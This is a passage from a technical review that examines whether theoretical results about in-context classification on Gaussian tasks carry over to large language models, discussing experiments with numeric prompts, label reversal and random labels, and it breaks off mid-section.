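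## Which conclusions can carry over to language prompts

On the simplest Gaussian tasks, averaging the labelled examples is the best possible rule, and a single attention layer learns it. A large language model also consists largely of attention layers and can also classify from labelled examples. It is tempting to infer that it averages too, but the inference needs four premises:

1. The results for small networks hold at realistic sizes.
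2. The layers of a language model can carry out the same procedure.
3. Pretraining on text produces weights that do carry it out.
4. Inside the language model, the examples in a prompt form roughly the pattern of a Gaussian task.

The results for small networks are well supported. Some theorems apply only in millions of dimensions, but simulations agree with the accuracy formula in far fewer. Language models can probably average examples too, because softmax attention with small scores behaves much like linear attention. But they also have fully connected layers and many other ways to solve the problem, so they may not use averaging.

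The premise about pretraining is the weakest. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims. The weaker is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The stronger is that the weights produced by text pretraining do this for every task. Hand-built networks and small trained transformers support only the weaker claim. Likewise, evidence that some weights implement averaging for a given task does not show that the weights produced by text pretraining do so for every task.

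The examples may or may not form a Gaussian pattern inside the model, depending on the prompt. Most of the differences discussed below are relevant to whether they do.

### Four ways to use a synthetic result

A result about Gaussian tasks can be useful even if some of these premises fail.

Kumano's construction shows that some setting of the weights lets a few attention layers infer a new noise covariance from the prompt. A language model with enough layers of a suitable kind could do the same, but pretraining may never find those weights. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi object that hand-built weights don't resemble those of real models. In a well-known construction for gradient descent, one matrix contains the factor $1/N$, so the weights would have to change with the number of examples, $N$. The key matrix would also be more than 99.99% zeros in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, whose actual matrices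 are far less sparse. Neither objection is decisive, because softmax attention already divides by the number of examples when its attention weights are nearly even, and rotating a network's internal coordinates turns a sparse matrix into a dense one that does the same computation.

A single linear attention layer can repeat the wrong labels in its prompt and still classify new items well. This benign overfitting is a counterexample to the general claim that an attention model that repeats wrong labels must also misclassify new items, and it holds regardless of how language models behave. Whether language models that repeat wrong labels also misclassify new items remains open to experiment.

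A hypothesis about mechanism needs the premise about pretraining, which only experiments on language models can support. In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) says that the hypothesis must imply a "signature", a pattern that a modern model would show if the hypothesis were right, and that the experiment must look for that pattern and for the conditions under which it should disappear. Induction heads have passed such a test, because removing the heads that attend to the previous token nearly disabled an induction head in a language model. The hypothesis must also specify which models and prompts it covers, since *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) points to recent evidence that models learn different strategies under different conditions.

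Numerical predictions, such as 85% accuracy with ten examples, need all four premises. They may not hold even when softmax attention replaces linear attention. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) predicts that error can keep falling, level off, or rise from "overthinking" as a model takes more intermediate steps. All three patterns reappeared with softmax attention, but the close match to the predicted exponential fall was for linear attention.

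### Label words already mean something

```
Sentence: A warm, funny film with a great cast. Sentiment: Negative
Sentence: The plot drags from start to finish. Sentiment: Positive
Sentence: Easily the best thing I saw this year. Sentiment:
```

On a Gaussian task, swapping the labels always swaps the right answer. In this prompt, the examples favour "Negative", but the usual meaning of the words favours "Positive".

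Suppose a model's prior probability for the reversed meaning is 1 in 1,000, and its probability that a label follows whichever meaning applies is 95%. Each reversed example then multiplies the odds of the reversed meaning by 19. That meaning's probability is 2% after one example, 27% after two and 87% after three.

Such a model eventually follows the examples, but short prompts break the symmetry between the labels. The number of examples it needs also does not depend on $d/\tilde R^4$. It can choose between two meanings with three examples in any dimension, whereas learning a new boundary takes more examples as the dimension grows.

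Conclusions about neutral labels, such as "A" and "B", are safer to carry over. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, sufficiently large models can still do linear classification when the label words are unrelated to the task.

### The model may already know the task

*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) concludes that when pretraining data mix many hidden tasks, in-context learning is more about identifying the task than learning it.

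Identifying a stored task can take far fewer examples than learning it by averaging. Suppose a model has stored 1,000 random mean vectors in 1,000 dimensions, and the prompt's task uses one of them with $\tilde R = 2$. With eight examples, the model can pick the right vector about 99% of the time and classify about 97% of new items correctly. Plain averaging of the same examples would classify 64% correctly.

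This is consistent with the lower bound on the number of examples that Magen and Vardi use, because that bound applies only to learners without stored knowledge. The accuracy limit of $\Phi(\tilde R)$ still holds.

Stored knowledge can also override the prompt. One test prompt in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* is "Cxx1h lives in Kjheergg. Where does Cxx1h live?" The base model answered Kjheergg, but a fine-tuned version gave Kjheergg a probability of only 16% and another city, Kxxh, 64%. A Gaussian task with a new $\mu$ in every sequence could not produce this kind of error.

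### An example is a passage of text

```
Sentence: The plot drags from start to finish. Sentiment: Negative
```

This single example takes up more than a dozen tokens. The theory puts $x_i$ and $y_i$ into one token, which *A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning* (2025) calls unrepresentative because in practice questions and answers appear in sequence. Reddy's induction circuit partly addresses this objection, because its first step attaches each item to its label.

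A harder problem is that $x_i$ is now a vector inside the network, so the experimenter no longer chooses $d$, $\tilde R$ or $\Lambda$. These quantities differ between layers, and a review's vector can also depend on the reviews before it. The theory therefore can't make numerical predictions, such as 85% accuracy from ten film reviews.

It can still predict the shape of the improvement. Let $z$ be the number for which $\Phi(z)$ equals the accuracy. Rearranging the accuracy formula for plain averaging gives

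$$\frac{1}{z^2} = \frac{1}{\tilde R^2} + \frac1M\left(\frac{1}{\tilde R^2} + \frac{d}{\tilde R^4}\right),$$

which is a straight line in $1/M$. For a given task with opposite means, any other fixed $W$ and any noise covariance also give a straight line, because the average score stays constant and its variance is always a constant plus another constant divided by $M$. Only the slope and intercept change. An experimenter who knows neither $d$ nor $\tilde R$ can therefore fit the line at two prompt lengths and test it at a third.

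### Each task has its own noise

```
Message: The pump on line 3 is leaking again. Team: Maintenance
Message: My badge no longer opens the side door. Team: Security
Message: A forklift hit the shelving in bay 9. Team:
```

In the messages, subject matter separates the classes and tone is noise. Film reviews are the reverse, so a stored matrix $\Lambda^{-1}$ that suppresses subject matter would improve classification of the reviews but worsen it for the messages.

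This casts doubt on the view that in-context learning is LDA with a covariance learned in pretraining. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) makes the related point that error in linear regression depends on how well the test tasks match the pretraining tasks.

The conclusion that depth helps is more likely to carry over, because Kumano's deeper networks infer the noisy directions from the prompt. But the constant in the error bound can depend on the dimension, the mean and the covariance. Kumano's tasks are also rotations of one another, whereas reviews and messages probably differ in both the strength and the direction of their noise.

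### The training loss covers all text

Frei and Vardi train a model on lists of labelled points and count only the error on the query's label. A language model trains on sentences such as "Whisk the eggs with the sugar, then fold in the flour" and must predict every word. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi consider this difference serious enough to use separate names for the in-context learning that each kind of training produces.

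The difference casts doubt on every result about the outcome of training, including convergence to $\Lambda^{-1}$, convergence to the max-margin direction, and the number of pretraining tasks required. Results about what a given rule does with a prompt don't depend on how the model learned the rule.

*From Copying to Composition* (2026) added artificial documents to language-model training. Each document defined endings for invented words, showed some combinations and gave the answers to queries. Training on these documents reversed which answer the models preferred on prompts of the same form, which shows how much the form of the training text can matter. In models with 7 to 8 billion weights, however, the gains did not extend to other tests of learning from examples. Practice on explicit tasks can therefore produce a narrow skill, which is a reason for caution about networks trained only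 on such tasks.

*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) brings some of the theory closer to text by allowing a few tasks to be common and many to be rare, and the items in a sequence to depend on each other.

### Examples have an order and may be unbalanced

```
Sentence: The sequel is funnier than the original. Sentiment: Positive
Sentence: The sequel looks gorgeous. Sentiment: Positive
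Sentence: The sequel has a perfect cast. Sentiment: Positive
Sentence: I left before the end. Sentiment: Negative
Sentence: The sequel is two hours long. Sentiment:
```

The average $h$ would be the same whatever the order of the examples. But in a typical language model, each token can attend only to earlier tokens, so reordering the examples changes their internal vectors. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi use this to argue that in-context learning is not equivalent to gradient descent on the whole set of examples, which also ignores order. Their argument rules out exact equivalence with any rule that ignores order, but a language model could still closely approximate such a rule.

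Three of these reviews are about the same film, so they aren't independent. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, calculate the effect for linear regression with linear attention. If the query is independent of the context, $N$ correlated examples are worth as much as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,N$$

independent ones. Here $\rho$ is the variance of the label noise, and $k_2$ is the sum of an example's squared correlations with all context examples, including itself, averaged over the examples. Suppose neighbouring examples have a correlation of 0.6, those two places apart 0.36, and so on. Then $k_2$ is about 2.1, and 40 examples without label noise are worth about 19.

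The error falls if the query is also correlated with the context, as in this prompt. Letey and colleagues found that it falls modestly for linear attention and much more for softmax attention. A linear theory may therefore underestimate how well a language model uses related examples.

Three of the four labels are "Positive". A single linear layer can't shift its boundary to account for this imbalance, but a softmax head can, so the linear layer's failure may not carry over to language prompts. The predictions for balanced, independent examples are still usable if the experimenter samples examples that way and averages over random orders.

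### The case for simple models and the case against

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, make the best general case for simple models. They compare solvable networks to the hydrogen atom, a simple system that physicists studied to learn what to look for in complicated ones. They also ask theorists to make falsifiable quantitative predictions and to state where a theory stops applying.

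Researchers often can't run the necessary experiments on natural text. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses artificial tasks because natural-language tasks have no single correct attention pattern whose sparsity a researcher could vary. Gaussian tasks also have a known optimal accuracy. If that limit were 85% and a network without stored knowledge of the tasks scored 95%, the experiment would have to contain an error.

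Diaz-Rodriguez calls the main weakness of idealised theory a "transfer gap", meaning that its theorems rarely predict anything an experimenter could observe in a real model, so experiments can't refute them. In *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) criticise most theories of in-context learning for either making strong assumptions or leaving out practical factors such as the choice of examples and the prompt template. Their own error bound depends on how smoothly the loss changes between the test prompt and pretraining data, and on the model's general ability to learn in context. The bound needs milder assumptions, but these two quantities are harder to measure than $d$ and $M$.

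Small networks may not show the same phenomenon as language models. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that in-context learning was not apparent in smaller language models and seemed to emerge with scale, whereas a layer with a few hundred weights can learn Gaussian tasks. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* accepts that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning but stresses that language models also rely on prior knowledge. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu et al., 2025) likewise concludes that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but is not an independent symbolic algorithm.

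Simon and colleagues concede that networks that are linear in their parameters, like the single layer here, often make learning appear to need more data than it does, and that each solvable nonlinear model captures only some of the behaviour of real networks.

The strongest argument for simple models is that their predictions can be refuted, but a refutation is hard to interpret. If a language model fails a prediction on film reviews, any of the four premises could be wrong, so experimenters have to remove the differences between the two settings one at a time. For example, writing Gaussian points as numbers in the prompt removes familiar tasks, and using neutral labels removes the meaning of the label words, but the model's weights still come from text.

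### Five predictions

If a language model classifies by averaging its examples, it should pass the following tests.

1. **Errors fall with more examples at the predicted rate.** The values of $1/z^2$ should lie on a straight line in $1/M$. A model that scores 85% with 10 examples and 94% with 40 should score about 90% with 20 and level off near 98%. A model that recognises a stored task would instead reach its final accuracy after a few examples. Rysmakhanov and colleagues attribute the steady benefit of longer test prompts in their theory to the averaging built into linear attention, so other architectures may stop improving earlier.

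2. **The model follows reversed labels.** Swapping the two labels throughout the context should swap every answer, at every prompt length. A model that also considers the meaning of the words would fail with short prompts and could pass with long ones. Passing only with long prompts would show that it uses the context labels, but not that it averages.

3. **The model repeats wrong context labels and still classifies new items well.** This should happen only at intermediate signal strengths. An induction head could also pass by copying the label of an identical item, so the more telling test is to separate the classes further. Averaging would then stop reproducing the wrong labels, whereas simple copying would continue. The mislabelled example must stay in the prompt, unlike in Chandrupatla and colleagues' tests of commercial language models, which hid each context example before asking for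 its label.

4. **The order of the examples does not matter.** Averaging gives the same answer for all 40,320 orders of eight examples. Language models will almost certainly fail this strict version, so the size of the effect matters more. Suppose a model averages but gives each example 5% less weight than the next one. Forty examples are then worth about 30 equally weighted ones, which is a small loss. But even an unlimited prompt would be worth only 39, so this model would also fail the first test.

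5. **Imbalance and feature geometry affect accuracy as predicted.** In the earlier one-dimensional task with 80% positive labels, a single linear layer classifies 84% of each class correctly. The best rule gets 95% of the common class and 62% of the rare one, so a preference for the common label is not necessarily a flaw. For geometry, suppose the noise doubles in ten of 100 directions, none of which helps to separate the classes, as might happen if the reviews covered many genres instead of one. At $\tilde R = 2$, the accuracy of averaging falls from 85% to 77% with ten examples and from 94% to 89% with 40. A model that rescales by the correct inverse covariance loses nothing.

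## Language models given Gaussian points as text

A researcher can write the points of an artificial task into a language model's prompt as plain numbers:

```
Input: 2.0000, 0.0000   Label: 1
Input: 1.0000, 1.0000   Label: 1
Input: -2.0000, 1.0000  Label: 0
Input: 1.0000, 0.0000   Label:
```

These are the three points from the first attention example, with the negative class labeled 0, and averaging them gives the answer 1. Without a familiar task or meaningful label words, a model can beat chance only by using the examples. But the model was still trained on text, and it receives each number as several tokens.

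### A test in 100 dimensions

Chandrupatla and colleagues ran this test on commercial language models alongside their label-noise simulations. They gave the models 5 to 40 labelled vectors of 50, 100 or 200 numbers, with each number written to four decimals, and asked for only the label, 0 or 1. The signal strength $R$ was either 0.3 or 6.45. The models were GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini 2.0 model that the figure captions call both "Gemini-2.0-mini" and "Gemini 2.0 flash". The project's earlier *DSC Capstone Q2 Project Report* lists Gemini 2.0 Flash, so that name is probably right. Both are small, inexpensive models from 2024 and early 2025, well behind the best models of 2026.

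The table shows Gemini's accuracy on new queries in 100 dimensions, next to what plain averaging would achieve:

| Context examples | Gemini, $R = 0.3$ | Averaging, $R = 0.3$ | Gemini, $R = 6.45$ | Averaging, $R = 6.45$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.70 | above 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.90 | above 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.83 | above 0.999 |
| 30 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.90 | above 0.999 |
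| 40 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.86 | above 0.999 |

Chandrupatla and colleagues don't state how many queries each score covers, but it was probably about 30, because most of the scores are multiples of 1/30. If so, the 0.70 in the first row is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 0.52 and 0.83.

The scores at $R = 0.3$ are weak evidence of whether the models can learn the task. No classifier can exceed an accuracy of $\Phi(0.3) = 0.62$ at this signal strength, however many examples it has, and averaging reaches only 0.52 with 40 examples. Distinguishing 0.52 from chance would take about 2,000 queries, so a perfect learner would also have appeared to fail.

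At $R = 6.45$, Gemini clearly learned from the examples, with an average accuracy of 0.84, but simple methods would do better. Averaging classifies 99.9% of queries correctly from a single example in 100 dimensions, and it makes fewer than one error in 10,000 with five examples in 200 dimensions. Even copying the label of the most similar of five examples would give about 97% accuracy, with nearly all the errors in prompts where all five have the same label.

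Gemini did about as well as a learner that averages correctly but looks at only the first few of the 100 numbers in each vector. With five examples, such a learner would reach an accuracy of 0.72 by using two numbers. With 40 examples, it would reach 0.86 by using four. Gemini may have worked quite differently.

Neither signal strength tests the accuracy formula well, because the best possible score is close to chance at one and close to 1 at the other. $R = 2$ would have been more informative, because at that strength the accuracy of averaging still rises clearly between 10 and 40 examples. A few hundred queries per setting would be enough to detect that rise.

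The project page describes an earlier set of runs that also included a Claude model. With 50 dimensions and five examples, all three models became more accurate as $R$ increased. Accuracy dropped sharply at 500 dimensions and above, especially for Claude and GPT-4o-mini. Some scores in these runs are 0.00, which means the model gave no valid answer, so part of the drop may come from failures to follow the format.

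### What hiding an example measures

Chandrupatla and colleagues also hid one labelled example at a time and asked the model to predict its label from the others. They call the model's accuracy on these predictions in-context accuracy, the same name they use in their simulations. They interpret the difference between in-context accuracy and query accuracy as an asymmetry between generalisation and memorisation.

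The measure has little to do with memorisation as the theory defines it. In the theory, the layer reproduces a wrong label because the mislabelled example is still in the prompt, and its similarity to itself contributes strongly to the score. Hiding the example removes that contribution.

When the labels are correct, a hidden example comes from the same distribution as the query, so predicting its label from the other $M-1$ examples is the same problem as classifying a query with $M-1$ context examples. Any rule should therefore be about equally accurate on hidden examples and queries. For Gemini at $R = 6.45$ in 100 dimensions, accuracy on hidden examples was 0.57, 0.80, 0.83, 0.86 and 0.93 as the context grew from 5 to 40 examples. The average is 0.80, compared with 0.84 for queries, and chance easily explains a gap of this size.

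Chandrupatla and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini often did better on queries than on hidden examples. If that gap is real, it probably comes from how they built the prompts. For example, if a prompt has the same number of examples from each class, hiding one puts its class in the minority, and a model that favours the more common label will tend to get the hidden example wrong.

### Accuracy falls as the number of columns grows

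An earlier paper, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), concluded that sufficiently large models can do linear classification in high dimensions. It tested Codex, a family of OpenAI models trained on code, on vectors of 16 random integers between 1 and 1,000. Each vector's label depended on whether it lay above or below a threshold not given in the prompt. With 16 examples per class and 100 test points, only the larger models managed the task.

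A much newer model contradicts the idea that scale alone solves the problem. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. They gave it whole tables of labelled numbers and asked it to classify new rows, without tools or code. (Garnelo works at Fundamental, a company that builds specialised models for tables and so has an interest in the outcome.)

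Their main experiment varied the number of columns while keeping the underlying problem as similar as possible. They multiplied each table by a random matrix, so that every new column was a mixture of the original ones. They then compared Opus with eight classical methods on 31 datasets. On the 11 benchmark tables, the classical methods stayed level or improved as columns were added, while Opus got worse. With about 16 or more columns, Opus did no better on most of these tables than always guessing the most common class.

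The other 20 datasets show this more clearly, because their points lie in a plane. Garnelo and Czarnecki spread the two coordinates over up to 64 columns, which adds neither noise nor information. Nearest-neighbour methods did as well as before, but Opus's accuracy fell rapidly. In the accuracy formula, extra dimensions lower accuracy only because each one adds its own noise, so the formula can't explain this drop.

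Class overlap doesn't explain Opus's poor accuracy either. When Garnelo and Czarnecki moved two classes apart until they no longer overlapped, every classical method succeeded, but Opus closed only about 40% of the gap between always guessing the most common class and full accuracy. Opus also failed on an artificial task with 32 columns and a noiseless linear boundary, even though plain averaging of the task's 120 context examples would classify about 82% of new points correctly.

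It is unclear which rule Opus applies to wide tables. Garnelo and Czarnecki compared its predictions with those of 252 classical classifiers, including several that compare class means, as averaging does. The best match agreed with Opus on only 64.8% of predictions. They also let each classifier switch to the most common class with a probability that depended on the number of columns, which raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points. This is evidence against averaging, but it isn't conclusive, because a model that averages and then makes many random errors in both directions would also agree poorly with every classifier. Switching only to the most common class doesn't model such errors.

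Another problem with the tests on ordinary tables, which Gaussian tasks avoid, is that the model may have memorised the data. Garnelo and Czarnecki removed all examples of one class from the prompt and then asked about items from that class. No method that learns only from the prompt could give the original label, yet Opus did so almost perfectly for two famous datasets, on irises and breast cancer. It had evidently memorised them, so Garnelo and Czarnecki left them out of the main analysis, along with two others.

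### In two dimensions, nearby examples decide

When each point has only two numbers, a researcher can draw a model's whole decision boundary. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) did this in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* by asking models to label every point on a 50 × 50 grid, which took 2,500 queries per picture. Each example in the prompts was a pair of whole numbers labeled "Foo" or "Bar". The models ranged from a Llama model with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-4o.

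All the models produced ragged boundaries with isolated patches of the wrong class, even with 128 examples of two classes that a straight line separates. Averaging would produce a straight boundary. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B were still about as accurate on test points as a support vector machine, because most test points lie far from the boundary. High accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence that a model is using a simple rule. Giving Llama-2-7B 256 examples instead of 8 improved its accuracy but did not smooth its boundary.

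In the pictures, shuffling the same 32 examples also changed the boundary, as did swapping the names "Foo" and "Bar". Neither would change the boundary of a classifier that averages the examples in each class. Even supposedly neutral labels apparently carry some meaning from pretraining. Some of the raggedness of the boundaries may come from running the open models at reduced numerical precision, since reducing it further changed predictions where the model was least certain.

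Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on 1,000 artificial classification tasks, which made their decision boundaries on new tasks much smoother. Training Llama-3-8B on linear two-class tasks alone also improved its boundaries on curved tasks and on tasks with three or four classes. Fine-tuning on the 128 examples of a single prompt did not help. Small transformers with 0.1 to 9.7 million weights, trained from scratch on classification, also learned smooth boundaries. The architecture can evidently represent smooth rules, so the doubtful premise is that pretraining on text produces them.

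Garnelo and Czarnecki found that Opus 4.6 made more orderly predictions. They gave it 60 labelled points in each of their 20 two-dimensional tasks and took a majority vote over ten runs to remove some of the randomness. Its predictions agreed with a Gaussian process, a method that gives nearby points similar labels, on 91.6% of the grid, and with copying the nearest example's label on 91.0%. The open model Qwen3-235B also matched distance-based methods best.

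This local rule resembles the similarity-weighted vote of a softmax layer more than the average of a linear layer. On a two-dimensional Gaussian task, the two rules give similar answers for most points. The difference matters more in high dimensions, but copying the nearest example would still have been about 97% accurate on Chandrupatla and colleagues' strong-signal tasks with five examples. A local rule therefore doesn't explain Gemini's errors there, and the model must also make mistakes when it compares long vectors.

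### Tokens, long prompts and written reasoning

One possible source of error is the way numbers are split into tokens. A number with many decimals becomes a string of fragments, which may make its size harder for a model to judge. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested this by rounding all values to one, four or eight decimals, and the accuracy of Opus didn't change. Rounding to four decimals in Chandrupatla and colleagues' prompts also loses little information, because the noise is thousands of times larger than the rounding error. Neither result rules out that splitting numbers into tokens makes them harder to multiply and add, since even short numbers are given as text.

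Prompt length is another possible reason for Opus's failures. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that each value in their tables takes about eight tokens, so 40 examples and a query take about 33,000 tokens in 100 dimensions and 330,000 in 1,000 dimensions. To test whether Opus could find values in long prompts, they added the correct answer as an extra column. Opus copied it almost perfectly, even from a table with 60 columns. Asking for half or a quarter as many predictions at a time didn't help either. Opus could find a single value in a long table, but it failed when the answer depended on combining many values.

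Written reasoning could help, because a model can store intermediate results in its own output. Chandrupatla and colleagues' test allowed Gemini and GPT-4o-mini to output only a label. Opus could write up to 16,000 tokens before its predictions. That isn't enough to work through the 32-column task in writing, because the task's 120 context examples contain 3,840 numbers, and copying each number once would take about 31,000 tokens.

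Opus's descriptions of its rules were also unreliable. In a separate experiment on the 20 two-dimensional tasks, Garnelo and Czarnecki asked it for both its predictions and the rule behind them. The predictions and the stated rule both fitted the data in six tasks, only the predictions fitted in four, and neither fitted in the other ten. Even if a model's stated rule is to compare class means, it may therefore be classifying the points in some other way.

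*The Curse of CoT* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that written reasoning helps much. On nine tests that required inferring a pattern from examples, models were on average 5.1 percentage points more accurate when they answered directly than when they reasoned step by step. The gap widened with more examples. These tests are mostly puzzles with an exact hidden rule, so the result may not hold for noisy classes.

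Letting the model run code would change what the experiment measures. With Python, it could fit a linear classifier in a few lines and would probably come close to the optimum on any of these tasks. Its score would then measure whether it recognises the problem and writes a correct program, not what its attention layers do with the examples. Garnelo and Czarnecki's results are also for Opus without tools, and newer models may do better.

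### Several classes with crowded centres

Most of these tests have two classes. *Transformers Can Learn Multiclass Classification In-Context*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, studies what happens when a task has many classes whose centres are unevenly spread. Its recipe starts from the matrix of class centres and fixes that matrix's singular values, $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how far the centres extend in different perpendicular directions. The stable rank summarises them in one number:

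$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + s_3^2 + \dots}{s_1^2} .$$

The stable rank equals the number of classes if the centres are perpendicular and equally long, and 1 if they all lie on one line through the origin. Frei and Vardi's centres are opposite each other, so their stable rank is always 1.

If four classes have unit noise and perpendicular centres of length 2, all four squared singular values are 4 and the stable rank is 4. If the squared singular values are 13, 1, 1 and 1, the stable rank is $16/13 \approx 1.23$. In one such arrangement, the centres still all have length 2 but form two pairs, and the centres in each pair are 1.41 apart, compared with 2.83 when all four are perpendicular.

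The paper shows that a higher stable rank improves in-context generalisation. This is partly because the task itself becomes easier. In the example, someone who knew the centres could classify 82% of items correctly at stable rank 4 but only 74% at 1.23. The paper also proves that linear transformers can learn such tasks with a nearly optimal number of examples per class, which extends guarantees like Magen and Vardi's from two classes to many.

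Its other result is that when some classes are more common than others in the context, queries from common classes are easier to classify and queries from rare classes are harder. A high stable rank makes this bias smaller. A linear layer with one score per class shows how the bias can arise. The layer adds up the examples of each class but divides each sum by the total number of examples, so the score of class $k$ approaches $p_k\,\mu_k^\top x$, which is weighted by the class's share of the examples, $p_k$.

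Suppose one class makes up 40% of the context and the other three make up 20% each. The table shows how often a query from a rarer class scores higher for its own class than for the common one, given unlimited context. At stable rank 1.23, the rarer class is the common class's close neighbour.

| Rule | Stable rank 4 | Stable rank 1.23 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing class means, ignoring frequencies | 92% | 76% |
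| Best rule for these frequencies | 88% | 59% |
| Linear layer | 81% | 24% |

When the class centres are crowded together, the linear layer usually assigns an item from a rare class to a common class nearby. The best rule also favours the common class, but far less.

The paper reports that observations on pretrained language models are consistent with its theory. If this means only that accuracy moves in the predicted direction, it is weak evidence that language models work like a linear layer, because any reasonable classifier does worse when the centres are close together. The size of the drop would be more informative. In the example, a language model that scored near 24% would be behaving like the linear layer, while one that scored near 76% would be comparing class means and ignoring how common each class is.

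## Language models given labelled text

With ordinary text in the prompt, a language model can again draw on familiar tasks and the meaning of the label words. To find out what the examples add, researchers change only the context labels. Plain averaging gives predictions for these changes. With 16 examples in 100 dimensions and $\tilde R = 2$, it classifies 89% of new items correctly if all the context labels are right, 77% if a quarter are wrong, 50% if the labels are random and 11% if all of them are reversed.

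### Random, abstract and reversed labels

The best-known result comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which tested six language models, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt had 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, and by 2.6 points on average for classification. The paper also tested two of the smaller models with examples whose labels were all wrong. In three of four comparisons, these examples still gave at least 92% of the benefit of correctly labelled ones. In the fourth, the model GPT-J did nearly 10% worse on classification.

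Replacing the examples' inputs with unrelated text usually lowered performance by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the input. So the examples evidently helped these models mainly by indicating the kind of text involved and the possible answers. Averaging can't have contributed much, because its performance would have fallen to chance with labels assigned at random.

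Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this ability task recognition and distinguish it from task learning, which is the ability to learn a new mapping from inputs to labels. When the labels are random, a model can only use task recognition. To isolate task learning, Pan and colleagues replaced the label words with numbers, letters or symbols. They randomly chose which one stood for which class in each prompt, because models tended to associate even "0" with "negative".

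The experiments covered three families of models on 16 datasets. With random labels, even the smallest models scored above chance, but accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew or prompts got longer. With abstract labels, accuracy rose with both model size and prompt length. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with real ones, while small models hardly improved with extra examples.

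Pan and colleagues concede that a model can succeed with abstract labels without learning a new boundary. It could recognise the reviews as favourable or unfavourable and then only have to work out which symbol stands for each class. With two classes, that is one bit of information. The curves for abstract labels were flatter on natural language inference, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. This would make sense if models can easily attach new labels only to classes they already tell apart.

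Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that recognition and learning compete during pretraining, and that models in which they compete more learn less well from context.

Reversing the labels makes the examples contradict the meaning of the words. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* used 16 examples per class and scored answers against the true labels, so a model with 90% accuracy that fully followed the reversed examples would drop to 10%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, and Google's PaLM models got as low as 31%. The original GPT-3 fell only to the level of guessing, and smaller models mostly kept giving their usual answers.

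Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM models better at learning the labels "foo" and "bar" but worse at following reversed labels. When the labels were reversed, none of the tuned models scored below chance against the original labels.

### Probabilities show more than accuracy

Accuracy changes only when a different label becomes the most probable, so a model can lose a lot of confidence without its accuracy changing. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured the probability that a model gives to the correct label. They tested LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with every number of examples that fitted into the prompt.

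Random labels almost always lowered this probability on tasks where the model already beat guessing. For Llama-2-70B on film-review sentiment, the average log-probability fell by 0.51, equivalent to multiplying a typical probability by 0.6. The harm grew with the number of examples. Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues missed most of this harm because they stopped at 16 examples, tested only one model with more than 20 billion weights and didn't look at probabilities.

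Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no model could have seen in pretraining. They took private messages that two of them had exchanged and asked the models who had written each one. Nearly all the models did better than chance, and the larger Llama 2 models did best. The models can't have done this by recognizing a familiar task, because nothing in the training text links either person's style to a label. The result shows that they learned a new rule, though they may have built it from familiar features such as punctuation or message length.

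With reversed labels, the models followed the examples more often than not, but their confidence levelled off below the level reached with normal labels. On film reviews, the average entropy (a measure of uncertainty that is at most 0.69 for two labels) was 0.17 higher with reversed labels for Llama-2-70B and 0.52 higher for Llama-2-7B. Telling the model about the reversal helped in short prompts but made no difference in long ones.

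Neither averaging nor the simple Bayesian calculation given earlier predicts this plateau. Averaging treats both labellings alike, and in the Bayesian calculation a few examples overcome the prior. But with the neutral labels "A" and "B", both assignments were equally easy to learn, as averaging predicts.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The models in these experiments date from 2019 to 2023, and their exact scores are out of date. Newer studies have mostly repeated the tests on small open models.

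Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight tasks and concluded that models of this size can't override the meaning of label words. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But this rate counts only predictions that match both the true label and the reversed one. No prediction can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model.

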